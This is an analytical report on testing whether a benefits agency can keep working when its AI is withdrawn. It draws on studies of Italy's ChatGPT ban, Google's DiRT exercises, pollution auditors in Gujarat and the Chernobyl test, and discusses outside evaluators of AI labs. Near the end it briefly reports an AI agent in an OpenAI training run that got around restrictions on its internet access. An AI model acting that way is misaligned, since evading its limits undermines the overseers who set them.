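Italy's data-protection authority banned ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, four months after its launch, and the service returned on 28 April. Economists have studied the ban's effects by comparing Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with users in nearby countries.

The first results covered only a few days. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users. On the first Monday and Tuesday of the ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50 percent less likely to publish a new software release. The difference was no longer significant over the next three working days. Their total activity did not change significantly at any point in the study. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had lost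 time looking for ways around the ban.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a revised version, has since replaced that paper. It covers more than 36,000 users over the first four working days, measures output more broadly and finds no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the Monday and Tuesday, but this effect shrank over the next two days. The 50 percent fall is therefore best treated as an early result that the later analysis did not support.

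Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Output in Italy was 6.4 percent lower during the ban. Compared with the last week before the ban, output was 8 percent lower in the first week, 3 percent in the second, 1 percent in the third and 7 percent in the fourth. Among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, output fell by 15.2 percent over the whole ban and had not fully recovered four weeks later. More experienced users showed no significant fall.

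Bonabi and colleagues argue that a four-day window was too short to show the effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own estimate for the first week is already 8 percent. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a person produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted contributions.

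The weekly figures are uncertain by six to eight percentage points in either direction, so the recovery in the third week and the relapse in the fourth may be chance. If they are real, an agency that stopped after three weeks would have wrongly concluded that its staff had adapted. The result for new users is more useful, because it suggests that the agency should report recent recruits' output separately and keep measuring for several weeks after the AI returns.

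The ban is weak evidence of how institutions would cope today. People had used ChatGPT for four months at most, it was an optional tool, and some got around the ban with software that hid their location. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, remained available. An agency that had relied on AI for years would probably see larger effects.

Newer studies mostly use outages, which are too short to show gaps that develop slowly. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, analysed share trading in five-minute intervals during 21 full ChatGPT outages. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a call centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than before they had it. This suggests that people can keep some of what they learn from an AI, but it doesn't show that they could work well without it for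 a month.

Outages seem to be getting more common. The internet-measurement company Ookla analysed problem reports from US users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot (Advanced Television, *AI risk surface has shifted*, 2026). It counted a disruption day whenever reports about one service exceeded ten times their usual daily level. It found six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude.

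On the morning of 3 September 2026, services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all failed, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, and the companies fixed them within two to three hours. If the benefits agency lost its AI for three hours of an eight-hour day, it could still decide almost 2,090 claims and would finish the day with no backlog. Frequent outages can therefore make an institution confident that it copes well without AI, even though it has never had to do so for long.

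### One long withdrawal or several short ones

Total delay to claimants grows faster than the length of the withdrawal. After the AI returns, the agency clears 500 more claims a day than it receives, so the backlog from each day of withdrawal takes 1.2 days to clear. The table gives total delay in claim-days, where 100 claims that each wait ten extra days make 1,000 claim-days.

| Length in working days | Backlog at the end | Days to clear it | Total delay in claim-days |
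|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1.2 | 660 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 2.4 | 2,640 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 6 | 16,500 |
| 10 | 6,000 | 12 | 66,000 |
| 20 | 12,000 | 24 | 264,000 |
| 35 | 21,000 | 42 | 808,500 |

The total delay grows with the square of the withdrawal's length, because a longer withdrawal affects more claims and delays each for longer. One ten-day withdrawal causes ten times as much delay as ten one-day withdrawals.

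One long withdrawal, however, costs the agency less than several short ones with the same total length. Suppose a full one-day test costs €200,000, of which €150,000 pays for preparation and evaluation and €50,000 for the day itself. Ten separate days then cost €2 million, while ten days in a row cost €650,000.

Ten short withdrawals spread over a year reveal hidden faults soon after they appear, and can cover different functions, offices and weekdays. They reveal almost nothing about tired staff or postponed work, because staff rest and catch up in between. One long withdrawal reveals those problems but leaves hidden faults undetected for the rest of the year. The agency needs both kinds, but most of its tests should be short, as with the hospital generators.

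The agency can greatly reduce the delay caused by the long withdrawal by limiting it to one office. Without the AI, one office falls behind by 60 claims a day. After 35 days it has 2,100 undecided claims, which all ten offices together can clear in about four days once its AI is back. The total delay is about 41,000 claim-days, roughly a twentieth of what the same withdrawal would cause across the agency. To protect claimants, the office could send claims to another office after ten days and count them as undecided.

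That office's staff would know that others could help, and they could still ask the head office for advice, so their output would likely be somewhat better than in a real emergency. Even so, a long test in one office is the most practical way to learn how quickly people tire and what they leave undone.

### Setting the length for each function

The agency should list each function's recurring tasks and deadlines and keep the AI out for at least one full run of the longest cycle. If that cycle is too long, or the function has no recurring cycle, the withdrawal should continue until the function's output stops changing.

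The agency has to decide in advance what counts as "stops changing". A workable test is that the averages of two successive weeks differ by less than 5 percent, or 70 claims a day. If daily output varies by about 100 claims, this test would almost always detect a fall from 1,400 to 1,200 between one week and the next. It would often miss a steady weekly fall of 50 in daily output, which would bring output down to 1,150 after five weeks. The agency should therefore check that overtime, errors and the number of postponed claims have also levelled off.

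For some of the agency's functions, the rule might work out as follows.

| Function | Longest cycle | Suggested length |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting applications | One week, since most post arrives on Mondays | One week |
| Deciding eligibility | 15 working days, the legal deadline | Two weeks everywhere, seven weeks in one office |
| Scheduling payments | One month | One month for a small group of claimants |
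| Rostering staff | Four weeks | Four weeks, so that people draw up and run a whole roster |
| Flagging fraud | Three months, the interval between updates of known fraud patterns | One week with a three-month-old copy of the patterns |

Two weeks is shorter than the legal deadline for deciding eligibility, but it is long enough to give a fair estimate of output. The seven-week test in one office measures what a two-week withdrawal can't. It is also long enough for claims in that office to reach the 15-day limit if its caseworkers decide seven a day.

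Some tasks, such as raising every benefit in line with prices, happen only once a year. The agency can test how staff handle them without withdrawing the AI for a whole year. It can schedule a short withdrawal for the week when the task is due, or ask staff to repeat last year's calculation from the records available at the time and compare their result with the AI's.

The length also depends on how long a real absence might last. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted almost three weeks, and a court case could take much longer. If the agency expects to need its fallback for three months, a test of one or two weeks can be enough to estimate the backlog, provided output is steady. To assess anything that could change in the second or third month, the agency needs a longer test in one office or a separate check, such as counting supplies or working from old data.

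## Who judges the result

After a withdrawal, somebody has to decide whether the agency passed, and the people who know most about it usually want it to have passed. The managers who delegated the work to the AI told the director that people could take it back. A failure would prove them wrong, and they might have to pay for training or fill posts they had left empty. The AI's supplier could use a pass to assure a regulator that the agency doesn't depend on its product. Caseworkers who fail can expect more drills. Claimants would suffer most from a false pass, but they have no say in the decision.

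Some of these interests can also favour a poor result. Caseworkers who want twenty empty posts filled may welcome one, and a supplier gains little from proof that its customer could leave. But a false pass does more harm than a false failure, because nobody repairs a fault that the report leaves out.

### Five roles

| Role | Main task | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Designing | Choose the functions, length and pass mark | A planner outside the teams under test |
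| Running | Remove and return the AI's access, apply the stop rules | A controller and a technician |
| Taking part | Do the work without the AI | Caseworkers and their managers |
| Judging | Compare what happened with the pass mark | Someone from outside the agency |
| Receiving the report | Order repairs, or limit what the AI may do | The agency's supervisory board |

One person can design and run a withdrawal, since both jobs require knowing the date and the plan. The controller, who runs it, can also judge a small test, such as withdrawing the AI's authority over one function in one office for a morning. She shouldn't judge a full withdrawal, because she will be too busy and the judge has to examine some of the controller's decisions, such as whether she stopped the test too late. The designer shouldn't judge a full withdrawal either, because she is unlikely to report that her test was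 too easy. People who take part should never judge, although the judge should ask them what went wrong.

The director is a poor choice as the only recipient of the judge's report because she approved the delegation and might keep an unfavorable report to herself. The board should receive it too, and should appoint and pay the judge. An agency too small to hire a judge could exchange judges with other agencies. Two agencies that judge each other have a reason to be lenient, so it is better to have at least three and draw lots for who judges whom.

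### Rules to settle beforehand

The pass mark should follow from what the fallback has to achieve. If the agency may need its caseworkers for D working days, and no claim may wait longer than 15 days, the formula for the growing queue gives the number of claims they must decide each day:

2,000D/(15 + D)

To pass, caseworkers need to decide 1,333 claims a day over 30 days, or 1,615 a day over the 63 working days in three months. Caseworkers who decide 1,400 a day would pass over 30 days but fail over three months, so the report should always state the period along with the verdict.

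If nobody fixes the pass mark in advance, the result will influence it. Suppose the mark should be 1,333 claims a day and the office averages 1,290. Someone will point out that this is close and that two people were ill. But people are also ill during emergencies, and at that rate the office would reach the legal limit after 27 days instead of 30.

Chance also affects the result. If output varies by about 100 claims from day to day, an office that can decide only 1,250 a day will average more than 1,333 over two days about one time in eight. An office that can decide 1,400 will fall short about one time in six. The agency could treat any two-day average within 140 claims of the 1,333 mark as undecided and follow it with a longer test. Until then, the office would not count as having passed, because otherwise managers would soon learn to prefer an undecided result to a failure.

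The pass mark also needs a limit on errors, because caseworkers could otherwise reach it by approving every claim. The agency might also require that every payment go out on time and that no requests reach the AI. An office fails if it misses any one of these conditions.

The judge needs records that the people under test can't change. The log of the AI's activity should come from the systems that receive its instructions, such as the payment system. The judge also needs records of the hours each person worked, when each claim was started and finished, the age and difficulty of the claims still open, and every request for help.

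Outside help should count as a failure if the event the agency is rehearsing would take that help away. For example, a call to the supplier's engineers is a failure if the withdrawal represents the supplier's departure, but acceptable if it represents a faulty update. If a test excludes all AI, a caseworker who consults a chatbot on her own phone breaks the rules. The agency should expect some people to try this, since some Italian programmers got around the ChatGPT ban. A call to a retired colleague may be allowed, but the judge should record it because that colleague may not be available next time.

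The board should keep a dated copy of all these rules. The designer can propose changes, which need the board's written approval, until the day before the withdrawal. After that, nobody can change the rules. If the mark proves unreasonable, the judge still reports the result against it and recommends a different mark for the next test.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that it matters who appoints and pays a judge comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit, and many hire and pay a private firm to do it. As safeguards, the rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor could also lose its certificate for inaccurate reports.

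Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this system for a random half of 473 plants. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom a central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit. The other plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, which suggests that some of their auditors never took all the measurements. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically ten days after the audit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

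Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors had reported 7 percent of readings above the legal limit for particles in smoke, while the colleges found 59 percent above it. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80 percent. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties.

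Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one. Because the same firms worked under both systems, the difference must come from their working conditions, not from better firms. The experiment can't show which condition mattered most, because the plants received all of them together. Reported pollution did jump at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing.

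The main lesson for the benefits agency is that certificates and rotation are not enough if the managers under test can choose and pay their judge. The board could draw the judge's name from a list of qualified people and pay that person a flat fee. A second person could then re-decide a random tenth of the 1,400 claims from a withdrawal day. That takes 20 days of a caseworker's time and costs about €4,000, compared with €200,000 for the test.

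The board could also look for results that are suspiciously close to the mark. Under the old system, 73 percent of auditors' readings for smoke particles fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19 percent in that range. If nine of the agency's ten offices report between 7.0 and 7.2 claims per caseworker when the mark is 7, the board should ask for the raw records.

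The method needs some adjustment because a withdrawal can't be repeated, whereas a factory's chimney can be measured again ten days later. The second check therefore has to rely on records. The size of the effect may not carry over either. About one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity supply as a penalty in the year before the study, and few managers at a benefits agency would have such a strong reason to obtain a false report.

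### Evaluators in other fields

Two federal agencies judge US nuclear emergency exercises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) assesses the response outside the plant, such as whether state and local authorities would warn the public in time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses the plant's own staff. FEMA gives its findings to the NRC, which licenses the plant and can require another exercise if the first didn't test the plan properly. Plant operators pay for FEMA's work through fees set by regulation, so they can't punish a strict evaluator by hiring another. This payment arrangement resembles the central pool used to pay auditors in Gujarat.

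NRC inspectors also examine the plant's critique of its own performance and compare it with the weaknesses they saw. The benefits agency should copy this. If its managers report the empty fraud worklist and the missing staff list before the judge mentions them, they will probably notice such faults between tests too.

The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), FEMA's general guidance for exercises, separates the roles clearly but does less to make the judge independent. Each evaluator watches one part of the exercise with a prepared list of tasks, and records what people do but does not help them. The ratings run from "performed without challenges" to "unable to be performed". But the organisation holding the exercise usually chooses the evaluators, who may be its own staff, and the participants discuss the draft report before it becomes final. That discussion corrects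 misunderstandings, but it also lets managers soften criticism. The benefits agency could let managers add a reply but not change the judge's text.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires certain firms to undergo a simulated cyberattack on their live systems at least every three years. A firm may use its own testers if its supervisor agrees, but it must use outside testers for every third test. Banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must always use outside testers. The firm hires and pays these testers, which was the weak point in Gujarat. To compensate, the supervisor approves the scope of the test and later confirms that the firm carried it out properly.

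A hired attacker also has a reason to be strict, because she builds her reputation by getting in. The agency could therefore ask an outsider to design a withdrawal that exposes its weakest fallback. Paying her for each fault would be a mistake, since she would probably report many trivial ones. The accuracy bonus from Gujarat avoids this problem.

### What a run of passes proves

Suppose every withdrawal has the same chance f of failing, whatever happened in the previous ones. The chance of n passes in a row is then (1 − f)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, the highest value of f still compatible with n passes is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

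f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For eight passes, f is 0.31, so two years of quarterly tests without a failure can't rule out a fallback that fails almost one time in three.

| Passes in a row | Years of quarterly tests | Highest failure chance at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 95% |
| 4 | 1 | 53% |
| 8 | 2 | 31% |
| 29 | 7.25 | 10% |
| 59 | 14.75 | 5% |

These figures are upper limits, and the true chance may be much lower. A fallback that fails one time in a hundred would pass eight times in a row 92 percent of the time, and one that fails one time in ten would do so 43 percent of the time. Eight straight passes are therefore only weak evidence of which kind of fallback is being tested.

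The judge's honesty also affects this limit. In Gujarat, about 44 of every 100 readings under the old system were actually over the pollution limit, and auditors hid about 29 of those 44, or two-thirds. If the agency's judge hid failures at that rate, eight reported passes would be consistent with a failure chance of up to 89 percent.

Repeated withdrawals are also seldom alike. If the AI receives four updates a year, eight quarterly tests cover eight versions of it, and the last pass may be the only one that applies to the current version. If each of the eight tests withdrew a different function, the agency has only one pass per function, which proves almost nothing. The tests are also not independent if they all fall on a Tuesday when the same expert is at work. If the agency has improved the fallback after each test, though, the fallback is probably better now than its average record.

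The agency can learn more from the measurements than from the pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose the rules-based program and the caseworkers together decided between 1,850 and 1,950 claims a day in all eight tests, and needed 1,615 to pass. The agency could then conclude that a result below 1,615 is very unlikely under similar conditions, which it could not do if it knew only that all eight tests were passed.

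### Outside evaluators of AI in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage describing the evaluators' tasks, which include reporting incidents and verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access.

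In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

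Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last objection seems the most serious, because an evaluator that depends on the company's permission has a reason to avoid offending it. Financial ties create a similar problem with another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and also runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties.

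OpenAI chose narrower arrangements. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who are not pre-approved. It also cites an outside researcher who noted that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but finds that it falls short of Altman's promise.

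Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that OpenAI lets Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. The benefits agency's judge should have the same right. If a manager kept her out of the payments office, she should say so in her report, or readers will assume she found nothing wrong there.

None of these assignments appears to cover working without the AI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what OpenAI's assessors will examine: whether models covertly work against their developers, how models change during training, how well OpenAI monitors them, and whether its own alignment tests miss anything. A company could do well on all of these and still be unable to keep working with the models turned off.

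The new state laws have the same gap. In September, California's governor signed two bills on outside assessments of AI. One sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. A registry could supply names for a random draw like the one in Gujarat, but auditors can assess only what a law or contract requires.

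Illinois goes further by requiring large developers of advanced models to hire an independent third party every year, from 2028, to check their compliance with the state's new AI safety act, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from tying payment to the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and nothing in the audit provisions stops it from choosing a more lenient one the next year. This was the main weakness of the old system in Gujarat. The auditor checks duties that concern catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons or a model that evades control, and none of them requires the developer to show that it can work without its models. The audit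 does not cover institutions that only use AI, like the benefits agency.

Still, developers could bring withdrawals within these arrangements. The Illinois bill requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the auditor checks whether it does. If a developer committed in its framework to withdrawing its own AI twice a year, the auditor would have to check whether it had. Anthropic's evaluators could do the same if the company made withdrawals one of its safety commitments.

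*Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review, proposes "proof drills" for any organisation that uses AI in its decisions. Staff reconstruct one recent case from records so that an outsider can follow it from start to finish. The file must show what the AI received and produced, which version was running, where the important information came from, who reviewed the case and what changed afterwards. The article suggests 72 hours as a possible time limit, to be adjusted to the risk. It treats a missing record as a weakness to repair and test again, not as proof of wrongdoing.

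A proof drill leaves the AI running, so an office could pass it even if none of its staff can decide a claim. But the judge of a withdrawal could use the same method, picking five of the day's claims at random and asking for their files, including which version of the AI last handled each one. If staff can't produce the files, they may also be unable to take over claims the AI has left half finished.

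### Whether the AI may help to judge

The AI could check all 1,400 decisions from a withdrawal day within three days, using only its spare capacity. But if its answers served as the standard, the agency would measure how often caseworkers agree with the AI rather than how often they are right.

Suppose each claim is either granted or refused, and caseworkers get 5 percent of claims wrong and the AI 3 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree about 108 of the 1,400 claims. A person who doesn't know which decision came from the AI can review only those 108, in about 15 working days, and still find 68 of the caseworkers' 70 mistakes.

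The method fails if people and the AI make the same mistakes, which is plausible for caseworkers who learned the job by approving its decisions. If they share 28 of their 70 mistakes with the AI, the reviewer finds only 42 and estimates their error rate at 3 percent instead of 5. She should therefore also check some claims on which the caseworkers and the AI agree. In a random sample of 200 of these, she could expect to find about four of the shared mistakes, enough to show that there is a problem. A model from another supplier may make fewer of the same mistakes, but the agency would have to test that first.

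The AI should have no part in setting the pass mark, keeping the access log or writing the verdict, whether or not it would try to influence the result. A supplier's update could change how strictly the AI checks claims from one test to the next, and nobody would know whether the caseworkers had improved or the standard had fallen.

### What outsiders miss

Anthropic's announcement lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, but people with one often lack the other. An evaluator from outside the benefits agency may see nine claims decided per caseworker and not realise that the hard ones are still undecided. She may not know that a table of rents is out of date, or that Mondays are always busy.

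An outsider can know somewhat less than a manager and still be the better judge if she reports what she finds. Suppose an experienced manager would notice 90 percent of faults and an outsider only 70 percent. If the outsider reports every fault she notices, the manager would have to report more than 78 percent of the faults he notices to do better. A manager who hid as large a share as the old auditors in Gujarat did would report about 31 percent of all faults.

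Unreported faults are expensive because the agency doesn't repair them. If the report to the board after each test omits two-thirds of the faults found, a fault lasts two and a half test intervals on average instead of half of one. With tests every 3.4 months, the agency's fallback would be broken about 26 percent of the time instead of 7 percent, and the expected loss would rise by almost €2 million a year. Two outside judges, each working ten days per test at €1,000 a day, would cost about €70,000 a year.

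The agency can make up for much of what the outside judge doesn't know by giving her an adviser who knows the work, such as a retired caseworker or someone from another benefits office. The adviser suggests where to look and explains what the records mean, but has no vote on the result. The judge could also spend a week in an ordinary office before the first withdrawal she judges, to learn what a normal mix of claims looks like. That would cost €5,000 at her daily rate.

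## Running a programme: first tests, stop rules and the return of authority

A full withdrawal that lasted for weeks and began without warning would be a bad first test for the benefits agency, even though a judge would learn the most from it. If hidden faults arise once every two years and nobody has tested the fallback for five years, the fallback contains two or three of them on average. Staff who had never practised would face them all at once while claimants waited for their money. Managers would struggle to tell which fault had caused which delay, and the director might never agree to a second test.

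Software engineers who practise chaos engineering, causing failures on purpose, face the same choice. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* says that the experiments that inspire the most confidence affect all of a service's traffic and are also the riskiest, so engineers should work up to them in careful steps. It reports from first-hand experience that some experiments meant for a small percentage of users spread to many more and had to be stopped in an emergency.

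Broad scope, long duration and lack of warning each make the others more harmful. If the AI makes no eligibility decisions for ten days, 6,000 claims are left undecided, or 8,800 if it also stops answering calls. If the withdrawal is unannounced, nobody will have arranged to pay claimants by hand. Until the agency has some experience, a withdrawal that is severe in one respect should therefore be mild in the others. A long one should cover a single function and have an announced date, and an unannounced one should last only a day.

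Before any of these, staff should talk through a withdrawal and then withdraw the AI's authority over one function in one office for a morning. This costs about €10,000 and can reveal expired passwords and missing instructions that could otherwise spoil a €200,000 test.

### Google's DiRT exercises

Google built up its Disaster Recovery Testing programme, or DiRT, in this way. Its site reliability engineers founded the programme in 2006 and began with role-playing exercises, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account from inside the company, describes how it grew. At first DiRT covered only critical services that the public used. Every major team had to write a safe, non-disruptive test of its own service. The organisers realised that some of these tests weren't very useful, but writing them got the teams involved. Over the next few rounds more teams joined,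 and the organisers accepted fewer weak tests.

The first major outage the organisers caused was of the servers that managed the company's source code. Several critical functions turned out to depend on these servers and had no second copy elsewhere. Once engineers had fixed those, the organisers moved on to a simulated earthquake. In a later exercise they took down several data-centre clusters and offices without notice, and staff resolved most of the problems painlessly. Claburn (2013), in *Google Vs. Zombies -- And Worse*, reports that the tests had by then spread to finance, human resources, security and customer support. Google still uses the programme to test people as well as machines. Nino (2026), in *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering*, lists removing people who might have important knowledge among its activities.

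A technical team of experts from across the company reviews every test beforehand, and each test needs a plan for undoing it. Engineers can first run a new test in a sandbox, an isolated environment, although its settings may differ from those of the live system. Coordinators make sure that tests don't interfere with each other. During the exercise, both groups sit in a command centre, where they follow every test and can reverse any of them. The benefits agency's controller needs the same overview, because two managers might plan withdrawals for the same morning, one of eligibility and one of calls, that are each harmless on their own but need the same caseworkers, without realising the conflict.

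Google protects its users by testing on capacity it doesn't need at the time. If engineers can't find the fix quickly, they stop the test before Google needs the capacity again (Treynor, 2020, *Building resilient systems to weather the unexpected*). At the agency, ten days without AI eligibility decisions, plus 12 days to clear the backlog, use up the spare capacity for 22 working days, so if applications rise every December, the withdrawal has to begin by the end of October.

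A test at a quiet time may reveal little. Kripa Krishnan, who managed DiRT, told Claburn that in one test her team made the network lose some of its data at a time of day with almost no traffic. Nobody noticed anything until the team caused a full outage.

DiRT lets teams exempt services that they know can't survive a test, but counts each exempt service as having failed. This avoids much of the danger of an ordinary exempt list, because every exemption records a fault that somebody still has to fix. Krishnan said that eventually hardly any applications needed an exemption. If the benefits agency already knows that its staff can't pay claimants by hand, it should likewise record a failure and train them, instead of running a test that would interrupt payments.

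These precautions don't always work. DiRT has caused accidental outages and sometimes cost Google revenue. Each exercise also takes hundreds of people several days. None of the accounts includes a count of the failures DiRT prevented, so the evidence for it is mainly the faults it found.

### The simulated earthquake

For the earthquake exercise, the organisers took down a data centre near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Some teams tried to move their services to their office workstations, but this failed because the organisers had also disconnected the headquarters. The outage also affected the login systems in ways few people had expected, and most teams couldn't get into their workstations. Unable to work, they all went to dinner at the same time and overwhelmed the company's cafes.

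Offices elsewhere had to cover the emergency shifts, but redirecting alerts to them depended on a system that the outage had affected. Another system, which tracked approvals for internal business, moved to its backup successfully but was useless there, because all the critical approvers were in Mountain View and only they could change the list of approvers.

The emergency communications plan needed several attempts. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40. On another call, somebody put the line on hold, and the hold music played to everyone else because nobody could remove that caller. Fixing one fault exposed the next, which is a good reason for the agency to repeat a failed test soon after the repair.

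In a separate test, a data centre had to run on generators for a long time, and its staff needed a six-figure sum for diesel. They didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put all the diesel on his own credit card. The benefits agency should check who can approve overtime or provisional payments when the director is away.

Hurricane Sandy in 2012 exposed a gap in Google's exercises. Krishnan said the company's systems coped well, but employees had flooded homes or no electricity, and their questions overwhelmed the incident managers. In a later exercise, Google bombarded those managers with messages about flights and expenses. The agency could make its own tests more realistic by having colleagues telephone the duty manager all day, posing as worried claimants, journalists and members of parliament.

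### When to stop

Google's command centre can use its judgement, but the agency should fix its most important stop rules in advance. It could stop a withdrawal when a new claim would have to wait ten working days, five fewer than the law allows. If caseworkers decide 1,400 claims a day, that means stopping when the backlog reaches 14,000 claims, on about day 23. The agency would then have about 12 working days before the wait reached the legal limit. It may need that time if the AI can't return at once, for example because its supplier has issued a faulty update during the withdrawal.

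The rule should be based on the wait, not the size of the backlog. If tired caseworkers decide only 1,200 claims a day, the backlog reaches 12,000 on day 15, which already means a ten-day wait.

Without a fixed rule, the people running the test will have to decide on day 23 whether to end it after spending weeks on it. They may want two more days to finish their measurements. Those two days add less than a day to the wait, so the request will sound reasonable, as will the same request two days later. After six such extensions, the agency will have reached the legal limit.

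A stop rule should protect people from harm, not save the agency from a bad result. If caseworkers decide 1,100 claims a day in a two-day test, their rate is well below the pass mark, but the backlog is still small, so stopping would only lose the measurement. The response also has to fit the problem, since returning authority to the AI is sometimes a mistake.

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| A new claim would wait ten working days | The AI resumes eligibility decisions |
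| Staff can't make a payment by its due date | The AI resumes payments, but other functions stay withdrawn |
| At least 12 of 100 rechecked decisions are wrong | Staff hold back the day's decision letters and look for the cause |
| Logs show that the AI is still acting | Technicians block it at the receiving systems, and it stays off |
| A flood or similar event brings in 3,000 claims in a day | The AI resumes every function it can perform safely |

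The limit of 12 errors is high enough that caseworkers would rarely reach it by chance. If they get their usual 5 percent of decisions wrong, they would reach it on about one day in 230. If their error rate has risen to 15 percent, they would reach it on about five days in six. Rechecking 100 decisions would take 14 people a day, who should come from outside the test.

The controller should be able to stop a withdrawal without asking anyone, and nobody should be able to extend it once it meets a stop condition. She also needs a rule for cases where she can't tell whether it has met one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for the company's own AI systems. When monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the on-call teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't,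 OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI announced that rule in August. On 20 September, an AI agent in one of its training runs got around the restrictions on its internet access. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic switch failed to trigger and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. The 30-minute rule may not have covered this kind of alert, but the delay shows why a written rule isn't enough. The agency should practise stopping a withdrawal at least once when nothing is wrong.

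### The Chernobyl turbine test

Early on 26 April 1986, a safety test at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine ended with the reactor destroyed. Hong Kong Observatory's *The Chernobyl accident* explains that the staff wanted to know whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling system until the emergency generator started. World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* reports that a similar test the year before had failed because the turbine's power fell too quickly. The team regarded the new test as mainly electrical and didn't coordinate it properly with the people responsible for reactor safety.

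The plan for the Chernobyl test required the reactor to run at 700 megawatts. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), an international expert group's revision of its own earlier findings, describes how the operators departed from the plan. They had kept the reactor at half power for about 11 hours, which wasn't planned. Its power later dropped to 30 megawatts, and they couldn't raise it back to 700. Instead of stopping, they changed the procedure on the spot and began the test at 200 megawatts, with the reactor highly unstable. The group concluded that when a test can't go as planned, staff should stop it and evaluate any changes through a process prepared in advance.

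The Chernobyl operators had no simple stop rule such as "no test below 700 megawatts", and no regulation prohibited them from running the reactor for long periods below that level. They also had a reason to continue, because earlier attempts at the test had failed. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, counts this as the fourth. The reactor was about to shut down for maintenance, so they would probably have had to wait a long time for another chance.

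The IAEA review concluded that disabling the emergency cooling did not affect the accident, although many accounts blame the protections that the operators had switched off. Staff had removed the fuses from the emergency cooling pumps and padlocked the valves shut, as IChemE describes, but the review found that the chief engineer had authorised them to disable the system. The operators had also blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines, as normal procedures required at such low power. The review still criticised them for treating protections lightly, since they had left the cooling system off for 11 hours while the reactor was producing power. It placed much more weight than before on the reactor's design, which made the instability possible.

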